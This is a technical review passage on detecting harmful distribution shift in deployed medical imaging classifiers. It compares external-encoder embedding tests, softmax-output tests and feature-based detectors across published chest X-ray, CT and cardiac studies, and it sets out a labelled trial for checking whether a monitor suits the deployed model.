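Nguyen and colleagues also give alarm rates for seven shifts that they classify as benign. They set each detector to raise an alarm on 5% of unshifted batches and gave it shifted batches of 128 cases. The table converts their results to alarm rates for two detectors, the softmax test and one that uses the Mahalanobis distance between each case and the nearest class in the deployed model's own features.

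| Dataset | Reference data → live data | Change in accuracy (points) | Softmax test | Own features, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men → women | +9.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes Readmission | Emergency → planned admissions | +2.3 | 60% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | One group of reviewers → another | −1.5 | 25% | 29% |
| Credit Default | University → graduate school | −2.8 | 24% | 100% |
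| Folktables | One US state → another | −3.1 | 29% | 88% |
| Bank Marketing | Summer → autumn 2008 | −4.4 | 98% | 95% |
| CelebA | Usual pairing of hair colour and sex reversed | −4.5 | 36% | 100% |

The populations really did differ, and the batches were too small for sample size to explain these alarms. The Adult Income task, for example, is to predict from 1994 US census records who has a high income. Fewer women than men had a high income, so a model that mostly predicts low incomes for women is right more often than it was for men. Both detectors raised an alarm on every batch, although accuracy had improved by more than nine points.

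Five of the seven datasets are ordinary tables. For the other two, Amazon Reviews and CelebA, separate networks turned the text and photographs into numbers, which the deployed model used as its inputs. Those networks were therefore part of the prediction system, so neither dataset is a test of an external encoder.

Averaged over the seven benign shifts, the softmax test raised an alarm on 53% of batches and the Mahalanobis detector on 87%. Over seven harmful shifts, the softmax test averaged 88% and the Mahalanobis detector 64%. The Mahalanobis detector therefore raised alarms more often when the model was still accurate than when it had got worse. The type of data may explain part of this, because most of the benign datasets are tables and most of the harmful ones are encoded images or text. On the two harmful datasets that are tables, the Mahalanobis detector raised an alarm on every batch.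 The monitor that Nguyen and colleagues designed to respond to harmful shifts raised fewer alarms on several benign datasets, but it still raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches in Diabetes Readmission and 98% in Bank Marketing.

Some of these shifts are benign only under a generous limit on accuracy loss. Nguyen and colleagues count a loss as harmful only above 4.8 points, a limit that comes from a statistical bound for 1,280 cases and not from a judgment about acceptable errors. Bank Marketing and CelebA would count as harmful with a limit of four points, and only Adult Income, Diabetes Readmission and Amazon Reviews would still be benign with a limit of two.

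### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) tested an external encoder on a natural shift, the arrival of COVID-19. The data were 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The deployed model was a DenseNet-121 that predicts 14 findings, fine-tuned on 10,000 X-rays from the same hospitals. The monitoring encoder was an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on public chest X-ray collections, and it had no part in the predictions.

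The team ran one MMD test on the autoencoder's 512-dimensional embeddings and another on the deployed model's 14 outputs. The second is a softmax test that uses MMD instead of the usual KS tests. They also ran a third MMD test on the two vectors joined together.

Kore and colleagues report the joint test's results for the pandemic. They compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods, and moved both periods forward through time. They extended any period that had too few patients. The test detected both the start and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. Over the same months, the deployed model's AUC, averaged over its findings, hardly changed.

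Because the reference period moved forward too, the second alarm came when patients with COVID-19 were becoming less common and the images were presumably becoming more like the model's training data again. The test responds to a change in either direction, including a return to normal. It also joins the encoder's embeddings and the deployed model's outputs into one vector, so the result can't show which of them caused the alarms.

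The stable AUC is weaker evidence of a harmless shift than it seems, because the correct answers came from a program that checks radiology reports for 14 labels defined before the pandemic, none of which is COVID-19. The model still ranked patients about as well for the old findings, but the AUC doesn't measure whether it was useful for patients with the new disease.

In further experiments, the team created shifts by replacing 5% to 50% of a 4,000-image sample with images from one group, such as men, inpatients or patients at one hospital. Average AUC again changed little for most of these shifts. The softmax test was nearly as sensitive as the joint test, which was usually more sensitive than the autoencoder alone. Tests that don't use an external encoder can therefore also raise alarms without a visible loss of performance.

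The joint test's sensitivity to a shift depended little on how many patients changed. It detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, which raised their share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, it needed a 30% addition, which raised their share from 62% to about 73% and involved more than twice as many patients. Kore and colleagues don't know the reason. They considered whether rarer groups are easier to detect, but inpatients and outpatients showed the opposite pattern. Young adults' X-rays may be easier for the two networks to distinguish, in which case the test measures how unusual the added patients' images are, not how badly the model reads them.

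Other monitoring work ties drift more closely to performance. CheXstray (Merkow and colleagues, 2023) combines scan metadata, the deployed model's probabilities and image features from a separate autoencoder into one drift score, as described in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026). Kore and colleagues object that such work still relies on falls in performance to show that its methods are useful. A score that rises when performance falls is useful, but that link alone doesn't show how often the score also rises when performance holds steady. A combined score also doesn't show what the image features contribute, since the probabilities or the metadata might account for the link.

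*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* presents MMC+, the successor to CheXstray, and the same limits apply to it. Its code is public but the hospital data are not, so outsiders can run the method but can't repeat the original analysis. Four of the paper's authors work for Microsoft, which has applied for a patent covering parts of the framework.

### Samples large enough to detect trivial changes

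A test becomes more sensitive as its samples grow, but the harm done by a shift stays the same. In the earlier example, the classifier is wrong on 10.4% of images from the old scanner and 5.6% from the new one. If the new scanner's share falls from 50% to 48%, the error rate rises from 8.0% to 8.1%. No hospital would act on such a change. An ideal test for a difference in scanner share, at the 5% level, would raise an alarm this often:

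| Images in each sample | Probability of an alarm | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 0.1 points |
| 4,000 | 43% | 0.1 points |
| 10,000 | 81% | 0.1 points |
| 20,000 | 98% | 0.1 points |

An MMD test on real embeddings is less sensitive, because the scanner is only one of many things that affect them. When Kore and colleagues added male patients to the live sample, the p-value of their joint test never fell below 0.1 with 500 images, even when the added men made up half the sample. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once they made up 40%. If half of the original patients were men, that is a rise from 50% to 70% male. A direct count of patients' sex would almost always detect that rise with 500 images. The self-supervised encoders tested by Roschewitz and colleagues usually detected a change of similar size with only 250 recent images. A sample size that causes few alarms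 with one encoder can therefore cause constant alarms with another.

Sample size also affects scores that look independent of it. Guan and Zhou describe a shift as "25 times baseline". Their baseline is the distance between the reference data and batches drawn from the same data, so it is mostly sampling noise. Larger batches have less of this noise, so the baseline shrinks and the same shift becomes a larger multiple of it.

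A hospital can limit these alarms by keeping the sample size fixed or by requiring the MMD to exceed a minimum value as well as being statistically significant. Either rule filters out trivial shifts, but would not have prevented the alarm at hospital 5, where the shift was very large and the model stayed accurate.

### When a disease becomes more common

The softmax test is especially likely to raise an alarm over a change in prevalence, because it detects such changes well. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity). At a prevalence of 10%, its accuracy is

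$$0.1 \times 90\% + 0.9 \times 80\% = 81\%.$$

If prevalence rises to 30%, accuracy becomes $0.3 \times 90\% + 0.7 \times 80\% = 83\%$, and the share of patients whom the classifier flags rises from 27% to 41%. The cumulative distributions of the predicted probability therefore differ by 0.14 at the threshold, so the KS statistic is at least 0.14. With 2,000 reference images and 500 recent ones, a statistic of 0.14 gives a p-value of about three in ten million. The test is almost certain to raise an alarm even though accuracy has improved.

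The change may still matter to the hospital, because the classifier now misses 30 cases of pneumonia per 1,000 patients instead of 10. If doctors take an unflagged X-ray to mean that a patient doesn't have pneumonia, their risk of being wrong has risen from about 1.4% to 5.1%.

### How many alarms mean harm?

The value of an alarm depends on how common harmful shifts are compared with benign ones. If $\pi_0$, $\pi_b$ and $\pi_h$ are the shares of monitoring periods with no shift, a benign shift and a harmful shift, and $a_0$, $a_b$ and $a_h$ are the alarm rates in each, the probability that an alarm indicates harm is

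$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi_h a_h}{\pi_0 a_0 + \pi_b a_b + \pi_h a_h}.$$

Suppose that of 100 weekly tests, 67 occur with no shift, 30 during a benign shift and 3 during a harmful one. Suppose also that the test raises an alarm 5% of the time when there is no shift and 90% of the time during either kind of shift. On average, it then raises 3.35 alarms with no shift, 27 during benign shifts and 2.7 during harmful ones. Only 2.7 of about 33 alarms, or 8%, occur during a harmful shift.

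No survey of hospitals supplies these proportions, so the 8% is only an illustration. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption changed | Alarms in 100 weeks | Share that indicate harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 8% |
| False-alarm rate cut from 5% to 1% | 30 | 9% |
| Test detects every real shift | 36 | 8% |
| Alarm over 50% of benign shifts | 21 | 13% |
| Alarm over 10% of benign shifts | 9 | 30% |

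A stricter significance level barely helps, even if we generously assume that it still detects as many real shifts. A more powerful test doesn't help either. Only responding less often to benign shifts makes much difference.

Alarms in different weeks are also not independent. A new scanner stays in use, so 27 alarms over benign shifts might come from just two or three events, each of which sets off the test every week until someone intervenes. Investigating them takes less work than investigating 27 separate events, but the repetition also leads staff to expect the next alarm to be like the last one.

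### The case for benign alarms

Kore and colleagues see an alarm over a benign shift as a reason to measure the model's performance again, not as a mistake, since without labels nobody knows yet whether the shift is benign. On this view, even an 8% chance of harm can be worth investigating. If the hospital labels 200 images after each alarm, it labels about 6,600 in the 100 weeks, compared with 20,000 if it labels 200 every week. It would still check 2.7 of the 3 harmful weeks on average. However, such a check finds only large losses. With 200 labels, an error rate of 8% has a standard error of about two points, so a rise to 17% would be obvious but a rise to 10% would not.

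This calculation assumes that the test detects 90% of harmful shifts, and it works only if staff can get labels when they ask for them. Staff use the alarm only to decide when to measure the model's performance, and they need the labels to tell whether anything is wrong.

An alarm can also be a sign that the hospital's performance checks are out of date. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that labels alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. The model is wrong about 7 of the men and 2 of the women, or 9% overall. The population then changes to 90% women. If the model's error rate for each sex stays the same, its overall error rate rises to about 19%. (Kore and colleagues give 23%, apparently because they divide the wrong alerts by the correct ones instead of by all alerts.) A sample of 90 men and 10 women would still give 9%, so the hospital would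 wrongly conclude that performance was stable, and the alarm would be justified.

Automatic labels can go wrong in a similar way. A program that extracts diagnoses from written reports may become less reliable when the patients change, for instance if doctors write about them differently. The deployed model's performance would then appear stable, or appear to change, because of errors in the labels. If the labels are prompt and reliable and performance hasn't changed, Kore and colleagues agree that a shift monitor isn't needed for safety, though it may still help a hospital understand which patients its model works for.

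Some alarms are useful even if the model's accuracy is unaffected. Luis and colleagues used RAD-DINO, a separate encoder from Microsoft, to monitor the inputs of two commercial chest X-ray products at a British hospital trust. They used its embeddings to look for individual unusual images rather than to run a two-sample test, and flagged 78 of 898 X-rays. Most of these had real problems, such as poor positioning or image artefacts. Staff can correct a badly positioned X-ray whether or not the product would have misread it. A separate check found the products' outputs stable for most findings, but the team didn't measure accuracy, so the number of flagged images that led to errors is unknown.

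The number of flagged images in that study can't be used to measure drift, because the team set its threshold a little above the 90th percentile of the scores of the same 898 images. It would have flagged just under a tenth of them whatever their quality. To detect a change, a hospital would have to set the threshold on earlier images and apply it to new ones.

The strongest reason to be cautious about calling an alarm benign is that average performance can hide harm. If a model's AUC for one of 14 findings falls from 0.85 to 0.71, the average falls by only 0.01. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, average scores changed by less than 3%, while F1 for individual diseases moved more. Some of that movement may be harmless, since F1 depends on how common a disease is even when the model treats each kind of patient as before. Scores for single diseases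 are also noisy, especially for rare ones, so a hospital that tracks all 14 will see some fall by chance.

The same problem arises with patient groups. Suppose the error rate rises from 8% to 20% for a group making up 10% of patients and stays at 8% for everyone else. The overall error rate rises from 8% to 9.2%, which is within a two-point margin. The shift is benign by the hospital's definition, but one patient in ten now faces more than twice the risk of a wrong result. An embedding test might detect the shift if the group's images have changed, but it wouldn't identify the group. Staff would need labels for enough patients in the group to find the problem.

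Once staff confirm that a new scanner is harmless, they can add its images to the reference sample so that the test stops responding to it. Updating the sample automatically is riskier, because a reference period that moves forward with time, like the one in the COVID-19 experiment, absorbs every lasting change after a few months, whether or not anyone has checked how it affected the deployed model.

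## When does the encoder stay silent while the deployed model gets worse?

A test on an external encoder's embeddings misses a harmful shift when the shift barely changes those embeddings. The encoder may place easy and difficult images close together, or the shift may affect only a few patients. The model can also get worse when the images that reach the encoder haven't changed.

The first two cases follow the same arithmetic. Divide the images into a group $A$ that the deployed model handles badly and a group $B$ that contains the rest. If the share of $A$ rises from $a$ to $a'$ and each group otherwise looks the same as before, then

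$$R_q - R_p = (a' - a)(\ell_A - \ell_B), \qquad \mathrm{MMD} = (a' - a)\cdot \mathrm{MMD}(A, B),$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the model's error rates in the two groups and $\mathrm{MMD}(A,B)$ is the distance between the groups' embeddings. Suppose small nodules go from 5% to 25% of images, and the model is wrong on 50% of them and 5% of the rest. The error rate rises by nine points with any encoder. The encoder only affects how many images the test needs to detect the change. Sampling noise in the squared MMD shrinks in proportion to the sample size, so if an encoder places nodules half as far from clear lungs, the test needs about four times as many images.

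### Fine detail

*CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026) measured how well 22 frozen encoders separate images with a finding from images without it, using 605,443 images, most of them chest X-rays. For each image with a finding, the study drew up to 4,000 images with the finding and the same number without it, all from the same hospital and X-ray view as the original image, and found the five nearest neighbours in each set. An image is discordant if its nearest neighbours without the finding are, on average, more similar to it than its nearest neighbours with the finding.

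An encoder with no information about the finding would make half of the images discordant, but only because the sets are equal in size. When the team shuffled the labels and searched all the images instead, the median discordance rate was 99.6%, because the much larger set without the finding contains closer neighbours by chance.

The table gives results for two large chest X-ray collections, averaged over 12 findings. The last column is the cosine similarity between an image's embeddings before and after the team covered the part that shows pneumonia or a collapsed lung. A value of 1 means covering that part did not change the embedding's direction.

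| Encoder | Discordant images | AUC of a linear head | Similarity after covering the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (chest X-rays) | 28% | 0.718 | 0.622 |
| DenseNet-121 (chest X-rays, with labels) | 34% | 0.722 | 0.845 |
| DINOv3-L (general-purpose) | 43% | 0.656 | 0.983 |
| Untrained network | 46% | 0.597 | 0.976 |

RAD-DINO, the encoder from the British monitoring study, did best. DINOv3-L was only slightly better than an untrained network, and no smaller or larger version had a rate below 40%. General-purpose encoders were as good as medical ones at detecting changes of scanner but much worse at separating chest findings.

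Some encoders give all images similar embeddings, so similarities from different encoders aren't directly comparable. A control within each encoder is more informative. Covering the diseased area lowered the similarity by 0.090 on average, and covering an equal area elsewhere lowered it by 0.062. Most of the effect therefore came from covering part of the image, whether or not that part showed disease. In retinal photographs, covering a lesion changed RetFound's embeddings about as little as it changed an untrained network's.

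These experiments don't test for distribution shift, and a discordance rate near 50% doesn't prove that a test would miss a shift. For glaucoma, the median rate was exactly 50%, but linear heads on the trained encoders still had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72. The embeddings contained some information about the disease, but too little to determine which images were nearest.

The study also suggests that an external encoder may often fail to separate the same cases that a deployed model misses. Linear heads missed 30% of discordant images with a finding and 17% of the others. Different encoders also tended to have the same discordant images. The overlap was significant in 606 of 660 comparisons, each covering two encoders and one finding. However, wrong labels could produce the same overlap.

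In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested smaller details by adding tiny dots, lines, squares and blurred patches to chest X-rays of about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. They then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings to recognise the altered images. For blurred patches of 4 or 8 pixels a side, all five encoders had AUCs between 0.500 and 0.503, which is chance level. A ResNet-50 trained end to end on the task reached 0.97 to 0.99 for the dots, lines and squares on one dataset, so those images did contain enough information to detect the changes. A 4-millimetre lung nodule would occupy about 0.01% of such an X-ray, slightly more than the 8-pixel patch.

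A test on a whole sample can detect a shift even when a classifier does poorly on single images, because the test combines small effects across many images. An AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations in the classifier's score, if the scores are normally distributed. With 2,000 reference images and 500 recent ones, a test on that score would detect the shift about 94% of the time if it affected every recent image. At an AUC of 0.502, the same test would need more than 300,000 images in each sample to detect the shift 80% of the time. An MMD test would usually do worse because it isn't designed specifically for that score, though it can detect some differences that a linear classifier can't.

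Muthyala's team found a similar weakness with real lesions. When they detected calcifications, nodules or masses from the whole-image embedding, the AUC differed by up to 0.243 between images with small and large lesions. Some of these figures are noisy, because only 142 of the 3,543 images show a mass and each size group in the test set probably has about a dozen of them. When the team instead averaged the encoder's features for only the patches around a lesion, the AUC was at least 0.899 for every encoder and type of lesion. The encoder therefore records much of this detail but loses it when it summarises the image in one vector, which is usually all that a monitor stores.

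Whether a softmax test detects such a shift depends on how the deployed model fails. If the model gives small nodules a probability of 40%, more nodules will change the distribution of its outputs. If it gives them the same low probabilities as clear lungs, that distribution won't change, and the test won't detect the shift.

### Harm in a small group of patients

Suppose one clinic supplies 5% of a hospital's X-rays and replaces its machine. The deployed model's error rate on the clinic's images rises from 8% to 48%, which raises its overall error rate by two points. The MMD is only a twentieth of what it would be if the whole hospital had made the same change, so the test needs roughly 400 times as many images to detect it. A separate test on the clinic's 25 images in each batch of 500 would be far more sensitive, but staff would have to know which group to test.

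The softmax test has the same problem. If only 5% of images change, no cumulative distribution curve can move by more than 0.05. In the earlier example with 2,000 reference images and 500 recent ones, a gap of 0.05 gives a p-value of 0.27, far above the threshold of 0.017. Chance differences between the samples would sometimes bring the p-value below the threshold, but the test would miss the change more often than not.

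A shift towards one patient group can be hard to detect even when the group is large, because each of its images may look ordinary. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with handwritten digits and ODIN, a method that uses a classifier's confidence to flag individual unusual images. They set ODIN to accept 95% of reference images. When the classifier had trained without any fives, ODIN flagged 80% of the fives it received. When the training data included fives, ODIN flagged only 4% of the images in a very unusual sample made up entirely of fives, because each image was ordinary on its own.

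Koch and colleagues then compared two tests on whole samples, the softmax test and an MMD test with a kernel trained on the shift. They over-represented either the digit five or tissue images from one Camelyon17 hospital by factors of 5, 10 and 100. They chose that hospital because a tumour classifier did worse on its images. They report that the trained kernel detected these shifts reliably.

This result provides little evidence about smaller shifts or frozen encoders. Fives make up about 9% of the digits, so if the factor is a sampling weight, even a factor of 5 raises their share to 33%, and a factor of 100 raises it to 91%. The kernel was also trained on examples of the shifted data, and the tissue training set contained 284,219 images. In the team's later retinal study, a shift to only women was much harder to detect.

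*Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) added a domain classifier to the comparison and concluded that it was particularly promising. The paper points out that hospitals could track known characteristics such as age directly, but often don't record the ones that matter. Neither study used an external pretrained encoder.

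An alternative is to test for a drop in performance directly. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether performance has fallen in any subgroup, then looks for changes in particular variables that could explain the fall. This doesn't depend on how an encoder arranges the images, but it requires labels. Average performance isn't a substitute for testing subgroups. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) found large, coherent subsets of shifted data on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse.

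### Small changes that mislead the deployed model

A deployed model can be very sensitive to a change that hardly affects the encoder. If a new compression setting adds a faint pattern $\delta$ to an image $x$, then for small $\delta$

$$\text{change in a logit} \approx \nabla s(x)^\top \delta, \qquad \text{change in the embedding} \approx J_g(x)\,\delta,$$

where $\nabla s(x)$ contains the sensitivity of the logit to each pixel, and $J_g(x)$ contains the sensitivity of each part of the embedding. The two networks have different sensitivities. A pattern that raises the logit at most of the pixels where it is sensitive can change the prediction, while its effects on the embedding cancel out.

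Adversarial changes are the clearest case because an attacker computes them from the deployed model's sensitivities. In experiments by Rabanser's team, the softmax test detected these changes about twice as often as the MMD test on an untrained autoencoder. The deployed model's own features may not help much either, since tests on them never reliably detected Bar-Shalom's weak adversarial changes.

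These results don't show how often an ordinary hospital change has such an effect. Muthyala's team showed that a trained network can respond to tiny alterations that frozen encoders barely record, but they trained that network to find the alterations. A classifier trained to diagnose pneumonia might ignore them.

A softmax test is well suited to this kind of failure because the model can't make new mistakes on these images unless its outputs change. The test misses the shift only if the changes cancel out, for example if as many predictions change from "pneumonia" to "normal" as the reverse, with similar probabilities.

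### Faults in the deployed model's preprocessing

The encoder and the deployed model usually have separate preprocessing steps, such as cropping, resizing or adjusting contrast. If $t$ is the deployed model's preprocessing and $f$ is its network, its prediction for an image $x$ is $f(t(x))$. The monitor computes $g(x)$, where $g$ includes the encoder's own preprocessing. A faulty update that replaces $t$ with $t'$ can therefore change every prediction without changing any embeddings.

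For example, some X-ray files store bright areas as high pixel values and others as low values, and a field in the file specifies which. If an update makes the product ignore that field, the product will process some X-rays as negatives. The monitoring encoder still reads the field correctly, so its test raises an alarm only at the false-alarm rate, however many images the hospital collects.

Routing errors can also send scans of other body parts to lung software. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) lists these errors among common deployment failures. The encoder can detect such an error only if it receives the same misrouted scans, which it won't if it takes its images directly from the chest X-ray archive.

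A softmax test can detect these faults when they change the distribution of the outputs. A test on the deployed model's own features can also detect them, but only if the live product records those features. If the hospital recomputes the features with a separate copy of the model, the copy may use the old, correct preprocessing, and the test would then miss the fault.

These conclusions are inferred from the path the images take, not from an experiment. Staff can run a check without labels by sending a fixed set of stored images through the live product after each update and comparing the outputs with the previous ones. If the vendor hasn't changed the model itself, the outputs should be the same.

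### New diagnoses for the same images

None of the three tests can detect the harm when the correct diagnosis changes but the images don't, for the reason given earlier under concept shift. A new guideline may also change who gets scanned. Koch's team mention increased screening as an example. The tests may then raise an alarm over the new mix of patients, but this doesn't show that some of the model's answers have become wrong.

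### Confident failures

Sometimes the deployed model fails while its softmax confidence stays high, and a signal from its features reveals the problem. *Self-supervised Out-of-distribution Detection for Cardiac CMR Segmentation* (Gonzalez and Mukhopadhyay, 2021) gives an example from heart scans. Three networks, each trained on scans from a different manufacturer's machine, outlined the left ventricle of the same patient. The Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline and is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.96 for the network trained on scans from the same source as the patient's, and 0.86 and 0.73 for the other two. The average confidence was 0.99 for all three.

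Averaging may explain part of this. If the ventricle and its edges fill 2% of the image, a fall in confidence there from 0.99 to 0.70 lowers the average by only 0.006. A monitor restricted to the outlined area might have detected the problem.

Their own method combines two signals from the segmentation network. The first is the network's loss on a self-supervised task that needs no labels, here matching altered copies of the same scan. The second is how much the network's predictions vary when parts of it are randomly switched off (MC dropout). They set each threshold to accept 95% of the familiar training scans. The table shows the share of unfamiliar scans that each signal failed to flag.

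| Training data | Confidence | Self-supervised loss | MC dropout | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens scans | 93% | 61% | 85% | 60% |
| Philips scans | 90% | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| General Electric scans | 91% | 91% | 23% | 19% |

Confidence was almost useless for all three networks. The self-supervised loss accounted for most of the detection for the first two networks but contributed little for the third. When the team changed the self-supervised task to edge detection, the loss missed 99% of unfamiliar scans for the network trained on Philips data.

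Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan use the deployed model's own features more directly. Their model outlines lung tumours on CT scans, and it marked at least one supposed tumour on almost 90% of 1,916 scans from outside its intended use, such as scans of kidney cancer and healthy abdomens. Their method takes features from four regions of each scan, each placed around a supposed tumour. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then uses these features to estimate whether the scan is suitable for the model. Its AUC was above 0.99 for the kidney and abdominal scans and above 0.93 for chest scans with other diseases, well above the AUCs of scores based on the logits.

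However, the forest had an advantage because it trained on examples of unsuitable scans, while the logit scores used none. The team found that 20 such examples could be enough, and also tested the forest on kinds of scan it hadn't trained on. The approach is practical for a hospital that can predict the likely faults, such as misrouted scans, but it requires access to the deployed model's features.

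Feature-based detection methods aren't always better than confidence-based ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that methods using richer internal representations held up better when the classifier's training changed. But *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 detection methods and found that feature-based ones lost more performance than confidence-based ones when the colour of an image artefact varied.

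In the chest X-ray experiments by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, confidence identified a head's errors with an average AUC of 0.868, compared with 0.659 for the Mahalanobis distance in the features the head used. Part of this lead probably comes from how the team set the decision thresholds. They chose thresholds that caught 80% of patients with each finding, and a typical head then also flagged about half of those without it. Since most findings are rare, most errors were false alarms, which by definition have scores above the threshold, while most correct answers had scores below it. Any measure based on the score would therefore separate errors from correct answers fairly well.

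All of these methods evaluate one image or scan at a time. A softmax test on a whole sample of images can detect some confident failures that a confidence threshold misses. If a model labels unfamiliar scans "pneumonia" with 99% confidence, its average confidence looks normal, but the share of pneumonia predictions rises and the test detects the change. The test fails only if the wrong outputs are distributed much like the usual ones. It may also need more images than a test on the model's own features, as it did with the unfamiliar objects in Bar-Shalom's experiment.

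### How often do encoder tests miss real harm?

The main encoder studies don't report how often an external encoder's test raises no alarm while a separate deployed model loses a known amount of accuracy, which would measure the problem directly. Roschewitz's team didn't report accuracy under their shifts. Kore's team measured performance, but it changed little on average under most of their shifts, which left few misses to count. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2025) compared eight self-supervised methods on 11 medical datasets, but it scored detection by whether an image came from a different dataset, not by whether a deployed model misread it.

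The table's entries therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. Those marked with an asterisk rest on reasoning alone. The encoder's entry for fine detail comes from experiments on single images, and its entry for small misleading changes comes from an untrained autoencoder. The entries for new diagnoses follow from a proof.

| Cause of harm | External encoder | Own features | Softmax outputs |
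|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | Weak signal or none | Alarm if the model represents the detail* | Alarm if the detail affects the outputs* |
| Small group of patients | Weak signal unless tested separately* | Weak signal unless tested separately* | Weak signal unless tested separately* |
| Small misleading changes | Often no alarm | Weak signal | Alarm likely |
| Preprocessing fault in the product | No alarm* | Alarm possible if the live product records its features* | Alarm if the distribution of outputs changes* |
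| New diagnoses for the same images | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Confident failure on unfamiliar images | Alarm likely* | Alarm likely, sometimes from few images | Alarm possible, but may need more images |

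## How can a monitoring team check that its encoder suits the deployed model?

A hospital's monitoring team can check before deployment whether its encoder misses harmful shifts by running the monitor on past or simulated shifts for which the hospital already has the correct diagnoses. Published results can't replace this test, because which harmful shifts an encoder misses depends on the deployed model and on the shifts that occur at that hospital.

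### A trial on labelled shifts

The trial has five steps:

1. Choose the performance measure, the margin, the significance level and the number of images per batch. If the team chooses them afterwards, it can adjust the margin until the monitor looks good.
2. Collect labelled images from as many different shifts as possible, such as scanner replacements, past outbreaks and other hospitals. Add simulated shifts by changing the mix of patients or altering the images. To simulate a fault in the product's preprocessing, the team has to run the images through the product itself.
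3. Measure the deployed model's performance on all the labelled images from each shift, and classify the shift as benign or harmful.
4. Draw many batches from each shift, and also from unshifted images that aren't in the reference sample. Run the encoder test and the softmax test on every batch and record the alarms.
5. Report how often each test raises an alarm over benign shifts, and how often it misses harmful ones.

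Suppose the hospital's classifier has an error rate of 8% and the hospital tolerates a rise of two points. The team finds six shifts, labels 2,000 images from each, and tests batches of 500. These results are invented:

| Condition | Error rate | Encoder alarms | Softmax alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.0% | 5% | 5% |
| Scanner A (benign) | 8.4% | 98% | 12% |
| More women (benign) | 7.6% | 85% | 6% |
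| Pneumonia outbreak (benign) | 8.6% | 40% | 95% |
| Scanner B (harmful) | 13.5% | 96% | 88% |
| More small nodules (harmful) | 12.0% | 15% | 35% |
| Preprocessing fault (harmful) | 21.0% | 5% | 99% |

Over the six shifts, the encoder test has an average detection rate of 57% and the softmax test 56%, so a benchmark that counts every detected shift as a success would score them about equally. But the encoder test raises an alarm on 74% of batches from benign shifts and misses 61% of batches from harmful ones, while the softmax test raises an alarm on 38% of the benign batches and misses 26% of the harmful ones. Running both tests, as Roschewitz and colleagues do, would miss fewer harmful shifts but add the encoder test's alarms on benign ones.

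These averages give every shift equal weight. A hospital that replaces scanners every year but has never had a preprocessing fault should give the scanner rows more weight.

The trial needs many labels per shift. With 2,000 images, an error rate of 8% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the team can tell that scanner A is within the two-point limit. With 500 images, the margin would be 2.4 points, and the team would have to record scanner A as undecided.

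The number of different shifts matters even more, because a thousand batches from one scanner still represent only one scanner. If a test caught all three harmful shifts in a trial, its miss rate for new harmful shifts could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. If it caught ten out of ten, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. These limits assume that future shifts resemble the ones in the trial. If the team uses the trial to choose between encoders, it should choose on some of the shifts and report the results on the others, because the winner's score on the shifts used to choose it will be partly luck.

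### Predicting the deployed model from the embeddings

A second check measures how well the encoder's embeddings predict the deployed model's behaviour. The team fits two simple models to the embeddings of labelled reference images, one to predict the deployed model's logits and one to predict its errors, and evaluates both on held-out images.

If the embeddings predict the logits poorly, the encoder may have lost information that the deployed model uses. Even with a good average fit, the embeddings can miss a shift that affects the model's output. If a fit explains 95% of the variance of the pneumonia logit, whose standard deviation is 2, its typical error is about 0.45. A shift confined to the unexplained part could raise every logit by that amount, turning a probability of 50% into 61%, without changing the embeddings.

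The fit to the deployed model's errors matters more for monitoring. The earlier bound on the damage, $\lVert u\rVert \cdot \mathrm{MMD} + 2\varepsilon$, is useful only if a smooth function of the embedding comes close to the model's expected loss. Anjidani and colleagues fit such a function only to estimate its norm, but the bound implies that how well the function fits also shows whether an encoder is suitable.

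A good way to score this fit is to sort the held-out images by predicted error and compare the actual error rates. In the earlier example, the model is wrong on 35% of low-contrast images, which make up a tenth of the total, and on 5% of the rest. The embeddings identify the difficult images well if the top tenth of the sorted images and the others have those same error rates, but not if the model is wrong on 8% of both. The share of variance explained is a misleading score because whether the model errs on a particular image is partly chance. Even a perfect prediction of the 35% and 5% rates would explain only 11% of the variance in individual errors.

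Embeddings that predict the model's errors well on reference data can fail after a shift, because they may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the errors. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of seriously ill patients and 5% of everyone else. In the reference data, the seriously ill make up 20% of patients, so the overall error rate is 8%. They are also the only patients X-rayed with portable machines, so an encoder that recognises portable X-rays but not serious illness predicts both groups' error rates exactly.

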